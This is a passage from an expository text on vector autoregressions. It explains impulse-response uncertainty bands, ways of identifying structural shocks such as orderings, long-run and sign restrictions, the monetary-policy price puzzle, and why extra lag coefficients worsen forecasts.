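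Nonlinear models give them up. Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2023), in *Inference for Local Projections*, illustrate this with a regression that contains a disturbed variable s, a second variable x, and the product s²x. If s starts at s_0 and rises by δ, the response is

βδ + φ(δ² + 2δs_0)x

where β is the coefficient on s and φ the coefficient on s²x. Let s be the interest rate, x some measure of debt and the outcome growth, with invented values of β = −0.2 and φ = −0.05. With x = 0, a one-point rise in the rate lowers growth by 0.2 points wherever the rate starts. With x = 1, it lowers growth by 0.25 points if the rate starts at zero and by 0.55 if it starts at 3. From 3, a two-point rise lowers growth by 1.2 points, more than double the effect of one point, and a one-point cut raises growth by only 0.45.

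Analysts can still compare two forecasts in such a model, but they must specify the starting conditions and the size and sign of the disturbance. Chen and Wang call the results generalized impulse responses.

### How the uncertainty bands are made

The coefficients are estimates, so the responses are too. Charts usually surround each curve with a band, which analysts construct in one of three ways.

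The delta method uses a linear approximation to obtain a standard error for each response. It calculates how much the response would change if each coefficient changed slightly, then combines these effects with the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients. For a single series with one lag, the response after h periods is a_1^h, and its standard error is approximately h × a_1^(h−1) times that of a_1.

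The delta method's approximation can be poor at long horizons. Suppose that a_1 has an estimate of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.1. The estimated response after eight periods is 0.17, and the delta method gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.50. But the 95 per cent interval for a_1 runs from 0.604 to 0.996, and raising its endpoints to the eighth power gives 0.02 and 0.97. The delta method's interval includes negative responses, which no positive coefficient can produce, and omits responses between 0.50 and 0.97, which occur when the disturbance is very persistent.

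Partly for this reason, the bootstrap is more popular. The analyst draws residuals at random from the fitted VAR and feeds them through the estimated equations to create an artificial sample. The analyst then estimates the VAR again on that sample and computes its impulse responses. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results at each horizon form the interval.

Estimated responses are biased in short samples, and the simple percentile bootstrap adds to the bias because it generates each artificial sample from the biased estimates. Lütkepohl also describes a case in which the percentile interval never contains the true response. If the true coefficient of a one-lag autoregression is zero, the true response after two periods is also zero. But the estimated response is the square of the estimated coefficient, so it is positive in every artificial sample and the interval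 lies entirely above zero.

Bayesian analysts draw sets of coefficients from the posterior distribution, which combines the data with a prior. They compute the responses for each draw and plot the range that contains a chosen share of them. For example, *Algorithm-Driven SVARs* (2026) plots 68 and 90 per cent bands for responses in a system of 13 variables. Such a band shows where the response probably lies, given the model, the prior and the data. A 95 per cent confidence interval, by contrast, is constructed to contain the true response in 95 per cent of repeated samples. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) explains that an informative prior introduces a bias, which makes it difficult to treat a Bayesian band as a confidence interval.

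A band's confidence level matters as much as the method used to compute it. Stock and Watson's bands extend one standard error either side of the estimate, which gives a confidence level of about 66 per cent. A 95 per cent band would be almost twice as wide.

### One horizon or the whole path

Most published bands are pointwise, so each interval applies to only one horizon. Software connects the ends of the intervals, which makes them look like a band for the whole curve, as Lütkepohl, Staszewska-Bystrova and Winker (2018) note in *Constructing Joint Confidence Bands for Impulse Response Functions of VAR Models*. The probability that the band contains the true curve at every horizon is lower than the stated level, often much lower. In benchmark calculations for horizons up to eight, *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) finds that 95 per cent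 pointwise bands contain the whole curve only 63 to 68 per cent of the time.

A joint band has to be wider. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate among the horizons, so with ten horizons a 95 per cent joint band consists of ten 99.5 per cent intervals. This is safe but usually wider than necessary, because the estimates at neighbouring horizons tend to be wrong in the same direction. The sup-t method allows for that correlation. It simulates the largest estimation error across the horizons, measured in standard errors, and sets the width so that this error stays inside the band 95 per cent of the time. In the benchmark calculations, the band extended about 2.75 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

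In *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017) computed sup-t and Bonferroni bands for the response of output to a monetary policy shock, and the sup-t band was about 35 per cent narrower. Their Bayesian version widens the intervals until the chosen share of response paths drawn from the posterior lies entirely inside them.

Even a joint band can hide the shape of the curves inside it. The plausible curves may all have the same hump and differ only in height, or they may peak at different times, and the band could look much the same either way. Sims and Zha (1999), in *Error Bands for Impulse Responses*, therefore recommended adding measures of uncertainty about the shape to pointwise bands.

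### Two common misreadings

An effect can be large even when its band includes zero, though readers often take such a band as proof that there is no effect. In Lütkepohl's West German system, a one-point innovation in consumption growth raises investment growth by an estimated 0.96 points one quarter later, with a standard error of 0.66. A band of two standard errors either side runs from −0.35 to 2.28, so the data are not informative enough to distinguish no response from a response of more than two points.

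The opposite mistake is to treat an interval that excludes zero at one horizon as firm evidence of an effect. In the same system, the response of consumption to income is 0.225 after one quarter, with a standard error of 0.115, and 0.261 after two, with a standard error of 0.108. Only the second is significant by the two-standard-error rule. With three series and two lags, four horizons need checking. After allowing for this, Lütkepohl can reject the hypothesis of no response at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

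Inoue and colleagues note that researchers commonly use pointwise bands to check whether a disturbance has an effect, although the bands are not designed for this. They propose drawing a separate band around zero to show where the estimates would probably fall if there were no effect.

It is also a mistake to read the response to an interest rate innovation as the effect of a policy, because the innovation may include the central bank's reaction to news. Lütkepohl warns that omitting important variables can make the responses worthless for causal interpretation even when the forecasts remain useful.

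Even if the innovation were a pure policy surprise, the response would describe a single surprise followed by the central bank's usual behaviour. In the example, the rate falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.11 points above its mean. Holding it one point higher for a year is a different policy, which Stock and Watson explain a VAR can represent with a series of surprises. In the example these would be 1, 0.4, 0.46 and 0.49 points in successive quarters. Growth would then be 0.375 points lower after four quarters, compared with 0.108 after the single surprise. But people might come to expect such surprises and change their behaviour, which the fixed coefficients do not allow for. A permanent change in the central bank's rule is harder still to evaluate, because that requires a model of all the causal links in the system.

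### When one innovation moves alone

The responses so far come from changing one innovation and holding the others at zero. This makes sense if the innovations are uncorrelated, but in the example their correlation is 0.45. When growth is one point above its forecast, the interest rate is on average 0.5 points above its own. If we include that rise in the rate, growth in the next quarter is 0.4 points higher instead of 0.5, and the rate is 0.6 points higher instead of 0.3.

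When two innovations are more strongly correlated, one may hardly ever move without the other. Suppose that both are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. When the first equals 1, the second averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of only 0.31, and it is zero or lower about once in a thousand times. A response that holds the second at zero is still computed correctly, but it describes an event that probably does not occur in the sample. Adding the second innovation's typical movement makes the event more realistic, but does not show which series moved the other, or whether something else moved both.

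## From correlated forecast errors to separate shocks

To find out what the interest rate does to growth, an economist has to split the correlated innovations into disturbances with separate origins. The usual starting point is to treat the innovations as weighted sums of n underlying shocks:

u_t = P ε_t

The shocks in ε_t are uncorrelated with one another and each has variance 1, so a shock of size 1 is one standard deviation. Column j of P holds the immediate effect of shock j on every series. Multiplying that column by Φ_h, the matrix of responses to unit innovations, gives the effect h periods later. The economist needs P to compute these effects, but the regressions do not supply it.

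### Why the data cannot choose

Since the shocks are uncorrelated and have unit variance, P must satisfy PP′ = Σ. With two series, Σ contains three separate numbers (two variances and a covariance) and P contains four, so one degree of freedom in P remains undetermined. With n series, n(n − 1)/2 remain undetermined, as Uhlig (2005) notes in *What are the effects of monetary policy on output?*, which gives 15 for the six series in Sims's original system.

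In the example, Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]]. Each of the following matrices reproduces it, apart from rounding. Their rows are growth and the interest rate, and their columns are a growth shock and a rate shock.

- P = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]. A rate shock raises the rate by 1 point and leaves growth unchanged in the same quarter.
- P = [[0.894, 0.447], [0, 1.118]]. A rate shock raises the rate by 1.118 points and growth by 0.447.
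- P = [[0.8, −0.6], [1, 0.5]]. A rate shock raises the rate by 0.5 points and lowers growth by 0.6.

Infinitely many other matrices also give Σ, because multiplying P by any matrix Q with QQ′ = I leaves PP′ unchanged. If the innovations are normally distributed, Σ is all we can learn about them from the data, so a longer sample would not narrow the choice of matrix.

Forecasting tests can't narrow the choice of P either. Point forecasts do not involve P, and the covariance matrix of their errors contains it only in the product PP′, which is the same for every candidate. Two economists could therefore disagree about how a rate rise affects growth and still publish identical forecasts and intervals.

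The equation u_t = P ε_t also assumes invertibility, meaning that current and past values of the series contain enough information to recover the shocks. Christiano says economists understood this assumption less well than any other in the early days of VARs. It can fail when more shocks drive the economy than there are series in the system, which he thinks is normally the case. If only a few shocks drove everything, adding series to a VAR would eventually make some innovations exact combinations of others, and this does not happen in practice. He nevertheless reports that invertibility held in most of the theoretical models economists had examined, for the kinds of shock VAR studies usually consider. News about future events is an exception.

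### Putting the series in order

In 1980 Sims solved this by putting the series in order and assuming that, within the same period, each shock affects only its own series and those after it. This makes P lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal. The Cholesky factor of Σ is the only such matrix with a positive diagonal that satisfies PP′ = Σ.

Suppose growth comes first. The growth innovation is then the growth shock itself, with a variance of 1. Regressing the rate innovation on it gives a coefficient of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The rate shock is the residual from this regression, with a variance of 1.25 − 0.5² = 1. This gives the first matrix in the list, which rests on the assumption that the interest rate cannot affect growth within the quarter, although the central bank may respond to growth at once.

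With the interest rate ordered first, the rate shock is the whole rate innovation, which has a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.118. A one-standard-deviation rate shock moves growth by 0.5/1.118 = 0.447, and the part of the growth innovation that the rate shock does not explain has a variance of 0.8. This gives the second matrix in the list, whose zero is below the diagonal only because the rows still show growth first. Under this ordering, growth can respond to the interest rate at once, but the central bank does not respond to growth until the next quarter.

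One quarter later, growth has moved by −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 under the growth-first ordering. Under the rate-first ordering it has moved by 0.5 × 0.447 − 0.2 × 1.118 = 0. The following table continues the two paths:

| Quarters after a rate shock of one standard deviation | Growth, with growth first | Growth, with the rate first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.447 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.161 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.177 |
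| 4 | −0.108 | −0.137 |

The two columns are close from the third quarter on but differ in the earlier quarters. Taken at face value, the right-hand column would mean that tighter money first raises growth by nearly half a point.

The forecaster has to use outside knowledge to choose the order. Firms take time to revise their investment plans, which favours putting growth first. Statistical agencies publish output figures after the quarter has ended, so the central bank cannot react to them within it, which favours putting the rate first. If both delays were complete, neither series could affect the other within the quarter, and the innovations would be uncorrelated unless a third shock moved both. Their correlation in the example is 0.45, but a system of two series and two shocks cannot include a third shock.

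Larger systems can be ordered in many more ways, and six series have 720 possible orders. An economist who cares only about the monetary policy shock has an easier choice, because that shock depends only on which series come before the interest rate and which come after. Christiano writes that early users clearly did not realize that ordering was one method among many, or that it involved economic assumptions. Stock and Watson use the term "structural VAR" only for systems whose assumptions about these same-period links come from economic theory.

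### How much each shock explains

A forecast error variance decomposition divides the variance of a series' forecast error among the shocks. Because the shocks are uncorrelated, their contributions add up. The share of shock j in the h-step error variance of series i is

[(Φ_0 P)_ij² + (Φ_1 P)_ij² + ... + (Φ_(h-1) P)_ij²] / Σ(h)_ii

where Φ_0 = I and the subscript ij picks the entry in row i and column j. The numerator adds up the squared responses to the shock, and the denominator is the total variance of the error.

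The variance of the two-step growth error is 1.2 under any ordering. With growth first, the rate shock contributes 0² + 0.2² = 0.04, or 3.3 per cent. With the rate first, it contributes 0.447² + 0² = 0.2, or 16.7 per cent. At long horizons the shares rise to about 10 per cent with growth first and 22 per cent with the rate first.

The two orderings do not give the lowest and highest possible shares for the rate shock. Under the third matrix in the list, growth falls by 0.6 at once and by 0.4 in the next quarter, so the rate shock accounts for (0.36 + 0.16)/1.2, or 43 per cent. Over all the matrices that reproduce Σ, the share runs from 2.9 to 97.1 per cent. The reliability of a published variance decomposition therefore depends on the assumption used to choose P.

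### Restrictions on the long run

In 1989, Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah proposed identifying shocks by their permanent effects. Christiano explains that if only one shock has a permanent effect on some variable, that is enough to identify the shock and trace its consequences. In a system of two series, Blanchard and Quah assumed that supply shocks could permanently change the level of output but demand shocks could not.

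In the example, a shock that moves growth by a and the rate by b in the first quarter changes the long-run level of output by (0.4a − 0.2b)/0.26. This is zero only if b is twice a. That condition and Σ together determine the temporary shock, which raises growth by 0.55 points and the rate by 1.11. Growth later falls below its mean by just enough to cancel the early gain in output. The shock looks more like a burst of demand that the central bank resists than a change of policy, but the restriction doesn't determine which it is.

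Blanchard and Quah concluded that supply shocks explained about a third of the variance of output over the business cycle, far below the 70 per cent that Edward Prescott had calculated for technology shocks using a theoretical model. Later studies with more series produced different estimates but did not return to Prescott's figure.

The method's weak point is that it restricts the sum of all future effects, which nobody observes. The restriction depends on the sums of the lag coefficients, and small errors in these can change the results a great deal. If the estimated coefficient on the lagged rate in the growth equation were −0.1 instead of −0.2, the immediate effect of the temporary shock on growth would halve, from 0.55 to 0.27 points. Christiano adds that the problem is worst when the true system has infinitely many lags, as most theoretical models imply, and the economist can include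 only a few.

### Restrictions on signs

Economists who distrust exact zeros can require only that the responses have the right signs. Uhlig assumed that for six months after a monetary tightening, prices and nonborrowed reserves (bank reserves not borrowed from the Federal Reserve) do not rise and the federal funds rate does not fall. He left output unrestricted because he wanted to learn how the tightening affected it.

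His procedure uses a Cholesky factor only as a convenient starting point. A computer draws random weights whose squares sum to 1 and uses them to combine the factor's columns into a candidate shock. It then traces the responses to that shock and keeps the candidate only if all the signs are right. To allow for estimation error, each repetition also draws new VAR coefficients and a new Σ from their posterior distribution.

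Such restrictions usually leave a range of answers. In the two-series example, if the only requirement is that a rate shock does not immediately lower the rate, the immediate response of growth can be anything from −0.89 to 1. Also requiring that growth does not rise narrows the range to between −0.89 and 0, but this assumes the sign of the effect being studied.

The data can't be used to tell which candidates within the range are more likely, so the band on the chart partly reflects how the computer draws the weights. Uhlig treats all admissible weights as equally likely and acknowledges that other priors would probably give different results. A combination of different shocks can also pass the test by accident. Christiano raises the same objection, arguing that in a model with many shocks, the estimated response converges to a mixture of the responses to several of them.

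### Outside instruments

An instrument is a series from outside the VAR that is correlated with one shock and with none of the others. For monetary policy, economists often use the change in interest rate futures in the half hour around a central bank's announcement. Little other news arrives in that window, and futures prices already reflect what traders expected.

The covariances between the instrument and the innovations are proportional to the policy shock's column of P. Suppose the instrument has a covariance of 0.4 with the rate innovation and −0.1 with the growth innovation. Then a policy shock that raises the rate by one point lowers growth by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 points in the same quarter. This method doesn't require ordering the variables, and growth and the rate may affect each other within the quarter.

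The economist cannot use the VAR to check whether the instrument is free of other influences. Traders may read a surprise rate rise as a sign that the central bank knows something good about the economy. The jump in futures would then reflect both policy and news about growth. If the instrument is only weakly correlated with the policy shock, the ratio of covariances also becomes very imprecise.

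### Generalised responses

The remaining option, the generalised response, avoids choosing. It describes what usually happens when one series comes in one standard deviation above its forecast and the other innovations take the values that normally accompany that surprise. In a nonlinear model, the term covers any comparison of two forecasts. For a linear VAR, the formula is Φ_h Σ e_j / √σ_jj, where e_j is a column with 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and σ_jj is the variance of innovation j.

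Generalised responses do not depend on the order of the series, because the calculation in effect puts each series first in turn. In the example, the response to a growth surprise starts at 1 for growth and 0.5 for the rate, as in the growth-first ordering. The response to a rate surprise starts at 0.447 for growth and 1.118 for the rate, as in the rate-first ordering.

Because these surprises are correlated, the part they share is counted twice. The squared responses to the growth surprise account for 96.7 per cent of the two-step variance of growth and those to the rate surprise for 16.7 per cent, so the "shares" add up to 113 per cent. A reader who interprets the 0.447 as an effect of monetary policy is unknowingly accepting the ordering that puts the rate first.

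### The price puzzle

Studies of monetary policy show how these choices affect results on real data. In textbook theory, an unexpected rise in the interest rate reduces inflation. But when economists estimated small VARs and traced the response of prices to a rate innovation, prices rose, often for many months. In *Interpreting the macroeconomic time series facts*, Sims (1992) found that rate increases tended to predict high inflation in several countries, and judged this hard to reconcile with effective monetary policy. The pattern became known as the price puzzle.

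Sims argued that inflation appeared to rise after an interest rate increase because small VARs left out signs of future inflation, such as commodity prices. When the central bank raises its rate in response to those signs, a VAR without them treats the increase as a surprise. Inflation then rises as the bank had feared, though by less than it would have without the increase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that news of rising costs has a variance of 1 and each unit of it adds one point to next quarter's inflation. The central bank responds to each unit by raising the rate 0.5 points. Independent policy shocks, also with a variance of 1, move the rate one for one and lower next quarter's inflation by 0.2 points. The rate innovation then has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and a covariance with next quarter's inflation of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A VAR without the news therefore shows inflation 0.3/1.25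 = 0.24 points higher after a one-point rate innovation. Adding a series that carries the news changes the estimate to −0.2, the true effect.

Reversing the order of the original series would not have solved this, because rearranging two innovations cannot recover a third variable. When Sims and others added commodity prices to their systems, the puzzle shrank in the data available in the early 1990s. It is not surprising that policy reactions are strong enough to produce the puzzle. Leeper, Sims and Zha (1996) compared several identified VARs and found in all of them that much of the movement in monetary policy was a systematic reaction to the economy. They point out that good policy should look like this, but it leaves few independent movements from which to learn what policy does.

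The remedy of adding commodity prices has worked less well on longer samples. Uhlig estimated a VAR with 12 monthly lags on US data from 1965 to 2003, using output, the GDP price deflator, commodity prices, the federal funds rate and two measures of bank reserves. He first used a conventional Cholesky ordering, with output and both price series ahead of the interest rate. Output fell after a tightening, as textbooks predict, but the deflator still rose a little before falling. He suggests that the extra decade of data may have made the remedy less effective.

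His sign restrictions remove the puzzle "by construction", as he says, because they discard every candidate that raises prices in the first six months. The typical shock raised the federal funds rate by about 0.2 percentage points and lowered the deflator by about 0.1 per cent after a year and 0.4 per cent after five. The more interesting result is that the response of output lay within 0.2 per cent of zero, on either side, with a probability of two thirds. The policy shock probably explained less than a quarter of the variance of revisions to output forecasts a year or more ahead, and perhaps less than 2 per cent.

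So the conventional finding that tighter money reduces output depended partly on the conventional assumptions, but it may still be right. In *The Systematic Component of Monetary Policy in SVARs*, Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2015) placed sign and zero restrictions on the equation for the central bank's behaviour and, like Uhlig, none on the response of output. They found that output declines. Uhlig's procedure may allow shocks that imply an odd policy rule. Their restrictions rule out such shocks, which seems a good reason to prefer their answer.

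### The argument about theory

Two critiques published in 1985 argued that a VAR could not support causal conclusions without the implausible assumptions of the large models, despite the method's reputation for doing so.

Cooley and LeRoy worked with money and income. Let money respond to income within the period with a coefficient θ, and income to money with a coefficient γ. The innovation in money is then

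(ε_1 + θ ε_2) / (1 − γθ)

where ε_1 is the disturbance to money and ε_2 the disturbance to income. If θ is zero, the innovation in money is simply ε_1, and putting money first gives the right answer. Otherwise the innovation mixes the two disturbances, and asking what it does to income has no definite answer, because that depends on which of them moved. A Granger-causality test cannot help. It concerns the lags, and a central bank could ignore last quarter's income while responding to this quarter's.

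If results barely change when the series are reordered, this shows only that the innovations are nearly uncorrelated. Many economists ran this check and found such stability reassuring, but Cooley and LeRoy thought they were wrong to do so. Suppose the two innovations in the running example were uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Every ordering would then give the same responses, with no immediate effect of the rate on growth. Yet P = [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] also reproduces that Σ, and with this P a rate shock immediately lowers growth by 0.6 points.

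They concluded that a VAR can summarize the data with any convenient choice of P, but that causal statements require a theoretical justification for that choice, which VAR users seldom gave.

In *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, Leamer (1985) argued that nobody can draw causal conclusions from a VAR without prior theory, except where someone has tried out the change in question. He thought variance decompositions were highly arbitrary and wanted to rename Granger causality "precedence". He was about as critical of the older models, whose builders had to treat doubtful restrictions as certain. He recommended expressing the doubt as a prior distribution and checking how much the conclusions depended on that prior.

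Sims (1986), in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?*, replied that any model used for making decisions must contain assumptions, all of uncertain validity. He claimed that VARs have the advantage of letting economists measure this uncertainty, and he identified a small model of the US economy to show how. In his Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, Sims (2011) recalls assuming that interest rates affect private investment only with a delay, and that the Federal Reserve cannot respond to output or the general price level within the quarter because the figures arrive too late. Further restrictions separated the demand for money from the supply.

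In this model, a monetary contraction reduced output, investment and the money stock and slowly lowered prices. Policy shocks accounted for only a modest part of the variation in output. Sims says later work with other countries, periods and assumptions broadly agreed with these results.

In the lecture, Sims concedes to his critics that his early VARs were statistical descriptions that he had interpreted with informal theory, and that policy analysis needed explicit restrictions. He also admits that he identified the 1986 model partly by looking for "reasonable" responses. Uhlig sees a danger of circularity here, since economists who keep adjusting a model until tighter money lowers prices and output cannot then present those responses as discoveries. Christiano finds it ironic that restrictions like those in the 1986 model, which set chosen same-period effects to zero, resembled the ones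 Sims had called incredible in 1980.

The critics were right about the logic, but Sims's more practical point still held that a few assumptions about one shock are easier to examine than hundreds spread over a large model. Both critiques accepted VARs for forecasting and describing data.

### What forecasters need to identify

Cooley and LeRoy's general rule is that researchers can use a VAR without identification to answer any question whose answer is the same under every P that fits the data. An ordinary forecast, which assumes policymakers behave as they usually do, meets this condition.

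Forecasts that depend on a future event are more awkward, because the same words can describe two questions. Suppose that someone asks for the growth forecast if next quarter's interest rate comes in one point above its own forecast. The answer depends on why it does:

| Reason for the higher rate | Growth in the same quarter | Growth one quarter later |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, the usual mix of causes | +0.4 | 0 |
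| A policy shock, with growth first in the ordering | 0 | −0.2 |
| A policy shock, with P = [[0.8, −0.6], [1, 0.5]] | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The first row uses only Σ and the lag coefficients. It gives the right forecast revision for a bank or a business that merely learns of the higher rate, since a high rate usually accompanies strong growth. A central bank deciding whether to raise the rate needs one of the other rows and must defend the assumption behind it.

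Policymakers also want scenarios for events other than their own decisions, such as an interruption in commodity supplies, a fall in the dollar or a change in taxes. Each needs its own identified shock. According to Sims, structural VARs seldom became the main model in central banks because they isolated monetary policy and treated the rest of the economy as a single black box, whereas the old large models could at least produce these scenarios, accurate or not.

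## Why extra coefficients make forecasts worse

An ordinary forecast requires a value for every lag coefficient, but it does not require knowing which shock caused which innovation. The forecaster estimates the coefficients from a limited sample, and the estimation errors carry over into the forecast.

### Counting the coefficients

Each equation of a VAR contains a constant and p lags of each of the n series, which makes np + 1 coefficients. The n equations together contain n(np + 1). The following table compares these numbers with 120 observations, or 30 years of quarterly data:

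| Series | Lags | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in the system | Observations per coefficient in an equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 39 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 43 | 301 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 241 | 4,820 | 0.5 |

The total number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of series. But the accuracy of a one-step forecast depends more on the number of coefficients in each equation, because least squares fits each equation separately to its own 120 observations. In the last system in the table, every equation has more coefficients than observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly and ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

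Thirty years of quarterly data also contain less information than 120 independent observations would. Litterman (1986) argued in *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that economic forecasters are mostly trying to predict business cycles, and that they have seen only a few of these. Collecting more series doesn't help much, because the series all move with the same cycles. Going further back brings in data from an economy that may have worked differently.

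### What each coefficient costs

The one-step forecast error has two parts:

y_(T+1) − ŷ_(T+1) = u_(T+1) + (B − B̂) z_T

Here z_T is a column vector containing a 1 and the latest p values of every series, B contains the true coefficients, and B̂ contains their estimates. The first part of the forecast error is the innovation, which would remain even if the forecaster knew B. The second is the error in the estimated coefficients, multiplied by the current data. The innovation occurs after the estimation sample ends, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add.

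Take one equation with innovation variance σ². Its estimated coefficients have the covariance matrix σ²(ZZ′)^(−1), so the second part of the error has variance

σ² z_T′ (ZZ′)^(−1) z_T

In a large sample ZZ′ is close to TΓ, where Γ is the average of zz′. Averaging over the possible values of z_T then gives σ²/T times the trace of Γ^(−1)Γ. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, and Γ^(−1)Γ is an identity matrix with np + 1 ones on its diagonal. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore about

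σ² [1 + (np + 1)/T]

Every coefficient adds σ²/T to the forecast error variance, even if its lag has no effect, where σ² is the variance of the equation's error term and T is the number of observations. In an example from Lütkepohl, a model of three series with eight lags has 25 coefficients per equation. With 52 observations, these raise the forecast error variance by 48 per cent.

For seven series, six lags and 120 observations, the factor is 1 + 43/120 = 1.36. For a univariate autoregression with six lags, it is 1 + 7/120 = 1.06. The VAR forecasts better only if the other six series reduce the innovation variance by more than 1 − 127/163, or 22 per cent.

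In the example of growth and the interest rate, adding the rate to the growth equation reduced the error variance by about 8 per cent. A reduction of that size would justify one extra coefficient even with 20 observations, but justifying 36 extra coefficients would take about 400 quarterly observations, or a century of data.

### Why the simple formula is too low

The derivation replaced ZZ′ with its large-sample average. In an actual sample, some combinations of the regressors happen to vary very little, and the forecaster then estimates their effects very badly. Samples in which the regressors vary more than usual don't fully make up for this. If the k regressors are normally distributed and independent from one observation to the next, the exact factor is

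1 + k/(T − k − 1)

which *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves using the average of the inverse of a random ZZ′. With k = 43 and T = 120 the factor is 1.57 instead of 1.36, and the break-even reduction in innovation variance rises from 22 to 32 per cent. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved more generally that least-squares predictions have more bias and more variance when the regressors are random than when they are fixed.

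The gap between the two formulas widens as k approaches T. A model of twenty series with five lags has 101 coefficients per equation. With 120 observations, the simple factor is 1.84 and the exact factor is 6.6.

The exact formula is still only a guide for a VAR, because the regressors are not independent over time. Each quarter's lags are mostly the previous quarter's lags moved down a place, and they contain past innovations. But the formula can come close. Katz and Weiss (2025), in *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models*, simulated 20 series from a VAR with one lag and estimated it from 180 observations, first with one lag and then with four. With one method, whose prior was so loose that the results should be close to least squares, the root mean squared forecast error rose 28 per cent, from 0.327 to 0.418. The exact formula also implies a rise of 28 per cent when the coefficients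 per equation increase from 20 to 80, while the simple formula implies only 14 per cent.

The problem also affects typical VARs. Estima's *VAR*, a manual page for the RATS econometrics program, describes 30 coefficients per equation and 120 observations as an average situation. Estimating those coefficients by least squares would raise the error variance by 25 per cent according to the simple formula and 34 per cent according to the exact one. Estima blames excess coefficients for the large out-of-sample errors of unrestricted VARs, and cites Fair's *An Analysis of the Accuracy of Four Macroeconometric Models* (1979), which included an unrestricted VAR in its comparison.

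### Why the fit improves anyway

A forecaster who looks only at the fit will not notice that extra coefficients make forecasts worse. Even an irrelevant lag improves the fit, because least squares gives it a nonzero coefficient that matches some of the noise in the sample.

*A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) shows that with k coefficients and T observations, the mean squared residual averages (1 − k/T)σ², while the mean squared error on new data is about (1 + k/T)σ². For the VAR with 43 coefficients, these are 0.64σ² and 1.36σ². Its typical forecast error is therefore 1.17σ, larger than the 0.80σ we would estimate from the residuals.

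If the lags of the other six series were useless, the VAR's mean squared residual would still be 32 per cent lower than the autoregression's, but its forecast error variance would be 28 per cent higher. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by T − k instead of T corrects the estimate of σ² but doesn't improve the forecasts.

A forecaster who compares models by their fit has to add a penalty for the number of coefficients. The criterion in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* includes such a penalty, and so do the information criteria that forecasters use to choose the number of lags.

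### More coefficients than observations

A model with as many coefficients as observations fits the data perfectly, but its forecasts are usually terrible. With more coefficients than observations, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the forecaster can choose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Forecasts may then improve again, a pattern that machine learning researchers call double descent.

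Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast US inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. As they added predictors, the forecast error rose sharply near the point of perfect fit, then fell and levelled off. They explain that adding predictors beyond that point can produce good forecasts if a few common factors carry most of the useful information and the remaining variation is spread evenly over many components. The noise the model has fitted is then spread so thinly that it hardly affects the forecast.

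Macroeconomic data sets, with 100 to 200 series and 200 to 700 observations, are too small for this to work well by itself. Carriero and colleagues therefore added artificial copies of the series, each with the same estimated factors but new random noise. They proved that with enough copies the method becomes a form of ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero. They don't consider having too many coefficients an advantage in itself. Their results support shrinkage but don't justify adding lags to an unrestricted VAR.

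### Why single coefficients are erratic

One reason why the lag weights in Sims's system kept changing sign is that successive values of an economic series are often very similar, so least squares has little information with which to separate their effects. The variance of the estimated coefficient on a lag is approximately

σ² / [T s² (1 − R²)]

where s² is the variance of the lag and R² is the share of that variance that the other regressors explain. If the equation has two lags with a correlation of 0.95, then R² is 0.90 and the standard error is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The sum of the two coefficients is much better determined, so when one estimate is too high the other is usually too low.

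Such errors can change the apparent behaviour of a series. Krippner (2019) simulated 20 samples of 30 observations from an autoregression with coefficients of 1.40 and −0.48, in which disturbances die out without oscillating. The least-squares estimates often implied oscillations.

Erratic coefficients harm forecasts less than they harm interpretation. If the weight on last quarter's inflation is 0.3 too high and the weight on the quarter before is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel whenever inflation was the same in both quarters. This is why each coefficient adds about σ²/T to the average squared forecast error, however closely the lags are correlated. But if inflation has just jumped from 3 to 6 per cent, the same errors raise the next forecast by 0.3 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points. The forecasts are therefore least reliable just after a sudden change, when people may need them most.

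### How errors build up over several periods

Forecasts further ahead are calculated from earlier ones, so a wrong coefficient is applied again at every step. Suppose a series is 4 points above its mean and its true coefficient is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.9. The forecast is too high by 0.4 points after one quarter, 0.68 after two and 0.99 after four. The error peaks at a little over 1 point and then shrinks, because both the true path and the forecast return to the mean.

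For one series with one lag and a known mean, the error in the coefficient adds about

h² a_1^(2(h−1)) σ²/T

to the forecast error variance h periods ahead. With a_1 = 0.8, this is 4.2 times as large at four quarters as at one. The variance due to the innovations grows only 2.3 times over the same horizon, so estimation error becomes relatively more important. With a_1 = 0.3, it almost disappears by the fourth quarter.

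The West German growth rates behave more like the series with the lower coefficient. In Lütkepohl's calculations for all three, estimation error adds about 10 per cent to the forecast error variance one quarter ahead but only 6 per cent two quarters ahead. Estimation error does the most harm when a system is close to instability, because errors in the coefficients can then push an eigenvalue above 1.

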